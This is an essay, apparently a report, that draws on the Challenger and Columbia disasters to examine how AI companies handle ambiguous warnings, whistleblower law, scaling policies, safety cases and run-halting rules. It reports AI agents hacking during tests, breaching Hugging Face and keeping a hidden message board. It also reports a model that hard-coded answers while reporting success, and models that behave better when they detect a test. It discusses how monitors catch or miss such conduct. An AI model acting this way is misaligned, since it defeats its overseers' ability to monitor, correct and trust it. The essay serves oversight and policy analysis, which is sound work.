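After the accident, many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, so NASA needed frequent flights. Mulloy admitted saying something like "when do you want me to launch, next April?", though he said people had quoted it out of context. The commission found that damage to the O-rings had led to a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy had waived six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

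Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to confirm it but changed her mind when she read NASA's records. She argues that the managers followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the boosters were an acceptable risk. She attributes that belief to the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a fault by accepting it a little at a time.

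The design of the shuttle's boosters didn't allow for any O-ring damage. When some appeared, the engineers treated it as an increased risk, investigated, found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. The next few flights came back undamaged. When damage appeared again, it seemed only slightly worse than what they had already accepted. Each decision to keep flying was defensible, but after several years the engineers and managers were accepting damage that would have alarmed them at the start. Senior officials couldn't easily see the trend, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on the people who worked on the boosters to tell them what mattered.

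Even a purely cynical manager would have had good reason to wait if he had believed there was a serious chance of an explosion. The accident grounded the shuttles for more than two years, while waiting would have delayed the launch by a few days. This makes Vaughan's explanation more convincing, at least for that night. The schedule still matters in her account because it influenced what seemed reasonable. NASA's managers questioned the engineers unusually harshly, partly because they were surprised that anyone would stop a launch over a flawed analysis. Vaughan may also be too generous in calling the decision a mistake with no misconduct, because a manager can follow every rule and still be at fault for not asking whether the engineers had agreed to the new recommendation.

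The threat of punishment may stop managers who know they are taking a serious risk, but Vaughan argues that it won't deter those who have come to see the risk as normal, because they don't expect harm. Employees of AI companies who fear that executives will choose profits over safety are describing amoral calculators, who take risks knowingly. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026 look more like the engineers Vaughan studied, since they saw hacking during a hacking test and thought it was normal.

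### The photographs that NASA didn't take

The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is a second test of the two explanations. A piece of foam insulation about two feet long came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour (NASA, 2011). Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. During the 16-day mission, they made three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

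The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted eight missed opportunities to find out more about the damage. In one case a NASA manager phoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment, but Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, had the search stopped. A week later another official accepted an offer of help but gave it low priority, because the management team had already decided that the strike was not a safety issue. Nobody took photographs. The damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

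These engineers were asking for much less than the ones at Thiokol, because a photograph wouldn't have delayed a launch. But the Board found that the engineers had to prove the strike was dangerous before managers would obtain images, and they needed the images to prove it. A safety researcher is in the same position when managers withhold the computing power needed to investigate a warning.

The schedule was tight in 2003 too. NASA was determined to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, which meant ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Managers had also grown used to foam coming off the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. No shuttle had been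 lost as a result. When it happened again in October 2002, managers for the first time classified it as less serious than an in-flight anomaly.

*Columbia* fits Vaughan's explanation better. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have wanted photographs if he thought the wing might be badly damaged, because losing the shuttle would ruin the schedule. He would have had no reason to request them if he thought foam was harmless. However, a manager under pressure might also prefer not to look. The Board largely agreed with Vaughan, but it had invited her to take part in its work, so its agreement is not independent support.

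The engineers also told managers that the strike didn't endanger the flight, although they still believed they needed photographs to be sure. Their computer model had predicted that the foam could have gone right through the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage, even though its designers had never intended it for such large debris. The Board thought the engineers should have given a range of uncertainty, and that managers should have asked for one.

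### Bad news that people keep to themselves

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when they aren't to blame for it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the "mum effect" in 1970. In their experiments, people who had taken a phone message for a stranger were more likely to tell him what kind of news it was when it was good than when it was bad. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews later research suggesting that the effect is stronger when the listener is the speaker's boss. Employees seem to filter what they say most heavily when they want promotion and don't trust their supervisor, though the evidence is inconsistent.

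A warning can become milder each time someone repeats it. At 5 a.m. on the day of the *Challenger* launch, William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre that oversaw the boosters, asked what had happened overnight. He heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather, but that everyone had agreed there was no problem. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

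Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from several industries about concerns they had kept from their bosses. Thirty-four employees (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation and damaging relationships at work. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

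The 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes people who held back once in several years as well as people who never speak, and about half of the employees said they were generally comfortable raising concerns. The sample was also a small group of part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking up. Nobody checked whether their concerns were justified.

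Employees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Many of those who held back on some subjects said they could still discuss their own tasks and projects. If AI companies are similar, a researcher may be willing to report a strange probe result but reluctant to say that her manager is ignoring such results or that the release schedule is reckless. Managers would then hear more about problems with the models than about their own failings.

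### What happens to people who speak up

Employees who fear that speaking up will hurt their reputation may be right. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared suggestions that challenge existing practice with suggestions that support it. He surveyed 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, then ran two experiments. Managers rated people who made challenging suggestions as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) reported that, in an earlier version of the research, managers also saw challengers as less competent, less dedicated and more threatening.

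The experiments are better evidence than the survey that challenging a boss causes lower ratings, because Burris could vary the kind of suggestion and keep the rest the same. The survey alone wouldn't show this, since weaker employees might complain more.

A request to halt a model nearly always challenges the company's existing plans, while a colleague who argues for deploying on Monday supports them. If managers in AI companies respond like those Burris studied, they will tend to think better of the colleague than of the researcher before they have compared the evidence. The researcher might do better by presenting her two-week test as a way to carry out the company's existing safety policy, but a policy that depended on such tactics would be a poor one.

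### Bad news that doesn't register

People may ignore a warning even when it is delivered clearly. Researchers who study failing software projects call this the "deaf effect". In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, people were more willing to continue with a troubled project when the person reporting the problems seemed less credible. This is partly sensible, because an unreliable source should carry less weight. But perceived credibility often depends on rank or manner, which have little to do with whether the warning is correct.

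On the afternoon before the *Challenger* launch, in a call that preceded the main conference, two NASA managers interpreted the same warning from Thiokol differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting more senior managers. Stanley Reinartz, his superior, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to pass the matter up.

The *Columbia* managers more actively favoured the answer they wanted. A tile expert told them the damage was only a maintenance issue, and the Board found that the managers welcomed this opinion and sought no others.

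### Near misses that look like successes

When a risky decision turns out well, people often conclude that it wasn't very risky. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Half learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

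If the 40% figure is right, the rover's past luck is irrelevant. It isn't very surprising either, since a rover would survive three such storms in a row about one time in five. A good record is some evidence that the figure is too high, and the participants might have suspected this, but it is hard to see how a few lucky drives could justify such a large difference.

The *Challenger* engineers had a near miss in January 1985, when gas got past the primary O-ring and the secondary ring held. One could take this as proof that the backup worked or as a sign that the joint had come within one ring of failing. A near miss is ambiguous in the same way as a strange probe reading from an AI model, but it is also easier to set aside because everyone is relieved.

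### How much of this applies to AI companies?

We have direct evidence from OpenAI that warnings failed to reach or persuade the right people. Its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board in July 2026 because staff who had seen it hadn't told them, though nothing suggests that those staff were afraid to. When two employees complained about monitoring, executives replied with a reminder about release dates, which is a fairly clear example of the deaf effect. OpenAI also repaired the weaknesses its agents had exploited and restarted the tests two days later, just as the booster engineers routinely fixed the latest fault and flew again. But all these examples come from one company in one year.

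The evidence that researchers keep worrying results to themselves is weaker. Kokotajlo and the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 all described a chilling effect there. Their reports are sincere, but they describe a mood and come from people in dispute with the company. Nobody has published a survey of how often AI researchers withhold such results. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter about the dangers of their work, which suggests that many do speak up, at least as part of a group.

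Only an analogy with the managers Burris studied suggests that AI researchers who ask for halts get lower performance ratings. The nearest known case is the formal warning OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner after his security memo, and the company disputes his account of why it later fired him. A proper test would compare the performance reviews of researchers who asked for halts with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

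Normalisation is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Coxon's remark that evaluation awareness is a daily fact of the work is consistent with it, since a model that detected it was being tested would once have been startling. But people also stop worrying about anomalies when they learn that they are harmless. To tell which had happened, a company would have to review the anomalies it had accepted and check whether it had explained them or only got used to them.

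Most of the differences between AI companies and NASA make ambiguous warnings harder to judge at AI companies. The booster engineers could inspect used O-rings from 23 flights of much the same design, while an AI company replaces its models every few months and has no past catastrophe to compare them with. Boisjoly also had a simple physical reason to expect trouble, since rubber stiffens in the cold. No one has an equally well-tested theory of when training produces a deceptive model. Most importantly, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

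An AI company can run a model a thousand times in a test environment overnight, whereas NASA couldn't launch a thousand shuttles at 31°F to measure how often they failed. The company therefore has less excuse for leaving a question about a model's behaviour unanswered when such a test would help.

### The warnings that were wrong

Lessons from disasters are biased because investigators start with a disaster and look back for a warning. Suppose managers set aside 1,000 warnings, of which 995 turn out to be wrong and five turn out to be right. All five inquiries will find an ignored warning, and the public may conclude that managers should listen to every warning.

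The warning about *Challenger* might have seemed like a false alarm. On the 13% estimate, the joints had up to an 87% chance of holding. If they had held, NASA's managers would have remembered Boisjoly as the man who tried to stop a safe launch with data he couldn't quantify, and the next cold launch would have been easier to approve. Even among the Thiokol engineers who gave the warning, all but one left the conference expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe, according to Vaughan.

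Photographs of *Columbia* might also not have shown the damage. CBS News reported that Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, said it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites could have detected it. Some engineers had at first doubted that such light foam could do much harm.

Some decisions would have been mistakes even if the shuttles had returned safely, such as leaving 16 flights off a chart and refusing a cheap photograph that might have settled an argument. The experiments on near misses and challenging employees avoid this bias because the researchers didn't choose their cases by looking for disasters. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* sensibly examines both successes and failures in monitoring to work out how strong a signal should be before it triggers a warning.

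In at least one famous case, most experts think an AI company was right to dismiss a warning. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's conversational model, LaMDA, was sentient. He based this view on his conversations with the model, and he published a transcript in which its replies described feelings and a fear of being turned off. Google said it had reviewed his claims, found them wholly unfounded and spent months discussing them with him. The company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and fired him that July.

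An employee with close knowledge of a model raised an alarm, his employer had a commercial interest in rejecting it, and he lost his job. From outside, this looks like a company overruling a warning about misalignment, but the alarm was about sentience, and a model could have feelings and still do exactly what its developers intended.

His evidence was much weaker than Boisjoly's. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would probably have produced similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also asked leading questions, telling the model that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the *Washington Post* reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it had given her the answer she wanted, but that is also the best explanation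 of the answers it gave him.

Google couldn't prove that LaMDA had no feelings, because nobody has a reliable test for them. It was still reasonable to reject the claim that it did, because the transcript was about equally likely whether or not LaMDA had feelings. The O-ring evidence was stronger, because damage was much more common on cold shuttle flights than on warm ones.

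## Can a researcher take ambiguous evidence outside the company?

A researcher who takes her evidence outside an AI company could lose her job for breaching confidentiality, as Lemoine did, even if her evidence is far better than his. Whether the law would protect her depends on where she works, whom she tells and what she claims. Her claim is awkward to make, because if she puts the probability of misalignment at 25%, she thinks the model is probably aligned.

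### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter known as Right to Warn. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at one of the companies. Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that year, also signed. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

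1. Companies won't use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with pay they have already earned.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. Staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

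They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". The researcher with the 40 transcripts has this problem. Her managers read her memo, disagreed with it and deployed the model, and none of that is obviously illegal.

The first principle was a response to a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week the company told former employees it was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Later that year Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements, according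 to Grassley's office.

OpenAI's retreat from non-disparagement agreements was more helpful to former employees who wanted to say they distrusted the leadership than to those who had evidence about a model. The company kept its confidentiality agreements, which stop former employees from publishing evidence such as a transcript.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had by then set up an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. Both were internal, so neither gave staff the route to regulators or independent experts that the signatories wanted. Researchers who appealed to the committee after the leadership overruled them would also have been taking their case to a group that included the chief executive. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI reorganized it.

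Companies have some good reasons to resist the letter's demands. Transcripts from an unreleased model can show competitors how it works, and a company may be unable to rebut a false claim about a model without revealing more. The signatories conceded that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go public, but they didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate.

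They had a weaker answer to the worry that staff would leak flimsy claims. The letter sets no standard of evidence, so "risk-related concerns" could include both a careful probe study and a chat transcript like Lemoine's. An independent organisation with the right expertise could filter out some bad claims, but only if companies let staff talk to it.

### What would she have to believe?

Whistleblower laws set a standard of evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is only a bill.

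| | Whom it protects | What they need reason to believe | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or the company has broken SB 53's safety rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
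| EU directive | People who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Their information about a breach of the AI Act is true | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| US bill | Current and former employees and contractors | The company has broken federal law on AI, failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", or left its technology open to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act |

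In all three, the belief has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends asking whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same thing in the same circumstances. Under that test, our researcher's expertise could count against her. A layperson might reasonably be alarmed by a high deception score, but another interpretability researcher would ask how often the probe fires on honest transcripts and whether anyone had read the other 960, so she would be wise to find out before she reports anything.

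These laws are mostly about dangers and breaches of rules, so they may protect her even though she puts the chance that the model is misaligned at only 25%. Something can be dangerous even if it will probably turn out fine. An engineer who thinks there is a one in four chance of a crack in an aircraft's wing can reasonably call the aircraft dangerous.

### California

The researcher probably counts as a covered employee under SB 53, because her job is to look for deception and the law's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A colleague on the product team who read the same transcripts might not count, and Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not either. Such employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of lawbreaking.

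Her next difficulty is SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

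Suppose one in 100 misaligned models with access to the company's code would cause harm on that scale. If there is a 25% chance that the model is misaligned, as she believes, the risk of such harm is one in 400. No airline would accept that chance of a crash on a flight, so it seems fair to call the risk material. But if 10% of models with that access are misaligned, as in the earlier calculations, the risk was already one in 1,000 before she ran the probe. If that is material too, SB 53 might protect a warning about every new model, whatever the evidence.

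A court could avoid this result by relying on the word "specific". The researcher can name the model and point to a dozen programs in which it cheated, which someone with a general fear of AI can't do. But she can't explain how a model that cheats on programming tests would come to kill 50 people. Her protection may depend on how much of that explanation an employee must be able to give, and SB 53 is too new for courts to have settled the question.

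The researcher would have a stronger case if the company had also broken a rule. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework has to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the company's framework promised an assessment before internal deployment and her managers skipped it, she could report that without giving any opinion about the model. She might also have a case if the company misled the public about catastrophic risk, although SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

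The rule on reporting incidents is less useful to her. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but that exclusion doesn't apply to the 40 transcripts, which came from ordinary programming tasks. However, a 25% chance of deception hardly counts as discovering an incident, and a company that refuses to build the second probe may never discover one it has to report.

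SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A covered employee can use it if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or a violation, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update her every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any she accuses. Her evidence would reach people above her managers, but possibly months after Monday's deployment. Anonymity wouldn't help her much, since everyone knows she built the probe.

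An employee who meets only the lower standard may also be unprotected from retaliation. The ban applies to employees with reasonable cause for their belief, so on a plain reading, someone whose belief was sincere but unreasonable could use the channel and still lose her job.

If the company fired the researcher and she had met the standard, she would only have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This rule is much more favourable to her than the one her managers applied to the model. It would be harder to use if the company sidelined her instead, because she would have to persuade a court that a long wait for computing power was retaliation.

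### The European Union

Suppose instead that she works in Dublin under an Irish contract. The main test is in Article 6 of the directive, which appears in the UK's archived copy of the first chapter, *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection* (2020). She needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that her information about a breach was true when she reported it. The directive counts reasonable suspicions as information, so she doesn't need proof. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) gives insiders the same advice.

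A misaligned model isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act, however. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so she would have to report that her company had failed to do this. Her 25% then matters less, because she is reporting what she saw her managers do. They would answer that they questioned her for an hour and added logging, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is an adequate assessment.

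A bigger problem is that her company is only using the model internally. Before the new protection began, Koivula and Koch wrote a guide explaining the directive to AI whistleblowers. They expected it to remain unclear whether the protection covered risks that arise solely from internal deployment, and warned that some member states might be late in adding the AI Act to their own whistleblower laws. She might therefore have to wait for the public release, by which time the company's engineers could have been using the model for months.

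The directive is the only one of the three that can protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper. It would protect her if she had already reported the breach and nobody had taken appropriate action, usually within three months. She wouldn't have to wait if she reasonably believed there was an imminent danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation. She could disclose trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal the breach. Nobody knows whether a 25% chance of misalignment in an internal model would count as an imminent danger, so she would be taking a large risk if she relied on that exception.

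A researcher in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that the EU Whistleblower Directive won't protect her from retaliation if EU law doesn't govern her contract.

### The American bill

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from Obernolte's office dated June, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Neither proposal currently protects researchers.

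If the Senate bill passed as written, it would work fairly well for a researcher with ambiguous evidence. It covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger that AI "may pose", so the researcher wouldn't have to believe that disaster was likely. The bill does require a reasonable belief, which is stricter than the good faith requirement Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

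Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove its wording about failing to respond appropriately. They say a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. The researcher's managers could point to their extra logging. The wording does have this weakness, but Gitau and colleagues probably overstate it, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably believes the response was inadequate. The researcher could argue that logging alone was too weak.

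The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, with no need to show that the company responded badly. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board members was about such lapses, so it might have qualified. A memo about a deceptive model would have had to pass the harder test.

The bill would give a worker who suffered retaliation her job back, double back pay and damages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts haven't settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. A senior researcher could therefore win her case and still lose much of what she stood to earn. Fear of that kind of loss made OpenAI's exit agreements effective.

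Neither SB 53 nor the bill protects a researcher who tells a journalist, so both would leave someone in the position of the whistleblower in *AI 2027* exposed. They also don't list independent evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, although Right to Warn asked for their inclusion in 2024. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, and neither text clearly covers that kind of conversation, even though METR would have been much better able than a senator to judge what he told it.

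### What could the recipient do with it?

Some of the researcher's evidence is easy to understand outside the company. Any competent programmer could read the dozen programs and see that the model had cheated. Her memo and her managers' reply would show what they knew and when. But the probe score means very little to someone who can't run the probe on the model's activations, compare the score with the score on honest transcripts, and try a second probe.

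The EU's AI Office is best placed to do this. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people upload documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions, so staff could ask the researcher how she trained the probe. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Office has had formal powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can seek access to a model through an API or other technical means. The auditing game described earlier suggests that an API alone might not be enough. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so the company would probably get to explain the probe result before anyone outside tried to reproduce it.

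The directive's chapter on *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection* defines follow-up to include closing the procedure, so even a conscientious official who can't tell whether a probe alarm is false may reasonably close it and do nothing more.

California's Attorney General can pass an employee's report to other agencies and sue the company for up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Anthropic. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to test a model or halt its deployment. But large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company had assessed the probe result as a serious risk but left this out of its summary, officials could compare the documents and ask about the omission without having to know whether the model was deceptive.

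Legislators can demand documents, question executives in public and change the law. Grassley said AI whistleblowers had already come to him, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*. But few legislators have staff who could assess evidence from a probe, and a hearing would probably focus on how the managers behaved.

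A journalist has the least access but can publish quickly and find other employees who have seen the same thing. Journalists can confirm that an employee emailed the executives by reading the email, but they can't confirm a 25% probability of misalignment by reading documents. The story may also overstate the evidence, because "Researcher fears AI is deceptive" attracts more readers than "probe may have reacted to test files". If the model later proved harmless, the company could cite the story as a false alarm for years, as sceptics still cite GPT-2.

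A researcher who isn't sure she has anything to report can get advice first. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. She could ask what false-alarm rate to expect from a probe trained like hers. Koivula and Koch also describe Psst, which stores encrypted information and can contact the person who left it only if others raise similar concerns. That could be useful if several people had each seen one weak sign and didn't know about the others. But neither service can run her model, so she would still need the company's computing power to find out whether the probe was right.

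## Which internal procedures would give ambiguous evidence a fair hearing?

Most outsiders can't run an unreleased model, so a researcher's best chance of finding out whether her probe was right is inside the company. Our researcher's managers read her memo and questioned her for an hour, but they decided how much evidence to ask for after they had seen hers, they were also responsible for Monday's launch, and nobody could make them explain their decision. AI companies and other organisations have tried several procedures that would change at least one of these conditions.

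### Thresholds agreed in advance

A company can decide before testing a model what result would delay its release. Managers then can't demand stronger evidence once they know what a delay will cost, and researchers can't settle for weaker evidence after seeing an odd result.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to have matching safeguards ready once a model reached a given level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' capabilities outpace the safeguards.

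The rule seems to have coped with ambiguity fairly well. Anthropic says that its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic says it put the stricter safeguards in place anyway when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. From October 2024, the policy had also put the burden of proof on the company, which had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold.

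In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Besides the argument about less careful rivals, it gave three reasons: its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, politicians had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards later models would need. For example, RAND judged in a report that the highest standard of security against state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

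Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for changing the rule openly. But people had relied on the promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Anthropic kept the rule while the safeguards were affordable, and removed the pause before it reached the levels at which keeping it might have been very expensive.

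Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve. If the claim that competitors would create much of the risk anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. A manager who wanted to dismiss a warning on those grounds would then have to convince people who don't run the company day to day. This check is useful, but the reports come out too rarely to affect a deployment that is only days away.

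OpenAI wants thresholds that bind the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They would first have to prove that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Greek site InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

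These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, whereas the researcher's evidence concerns what it may be inclined to do. In its incident report on the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI promises thresholds for misaligned behaviour in reinforcement learning. These would determine whether staff contain the model at once, fix it during training or fix it before the next run.

### Safety cases before training continues

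A threshold only works if somebody notices that a model has crossed it. A safety case requires the developers to argue that the model is safe before they continue, so they have to account for an unexplained result too, not just the researcher who found it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a review procedure for frontier reinforcement learning, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Under the proposal, the training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Someone else then looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief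 scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, later undermines the case, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

Under these rules, the 40 transcripts would be a gap in the team's argument, and the team would have to explain why its model hard-coded answers and reported success. The researcher wouldn't need to show that the model is deceptive.

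A team that is already sure of the answer can write a bad safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines, that a list of known risks may leave out the one that matters. He thinks even full compliance wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, though he would still like OpenAI to comply.

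OpenAI's guidelines also don't extend beyond reinforcement learning, while the academic proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* deals primarily with internal deployment. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage, including internal use. By its own account, the company has therefore carried out at least part of the proposal, and the researcher's model would now need a review before Monday. But OpenAI said only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the result, and a review is less strict than a safety case with a dissent attached.

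### Authority to stop a run

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run could continue despite a network alarm. Under the 30-minute rule the company adopted afterwards, a run with a serious alarm is stopped unless staff can show that the alarm is false.

The alarms come partly from tools like the researcher's probe. Help Net Security reports that these classifiers check every token the model produces. It says the rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol and, since August, all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, a serious expense that suggests OpenAI is committed to it.

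OpenAI claims in its incident report that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had written openly about cheating, but a company that tests a new alarm on an incident it has already studied will tend to get a good result. The breach of 20 September was a fairer test. The monitoring worked within minutes, but Mint reported that the run went on for about two and a half hours, which looks much longer than the rule allows.

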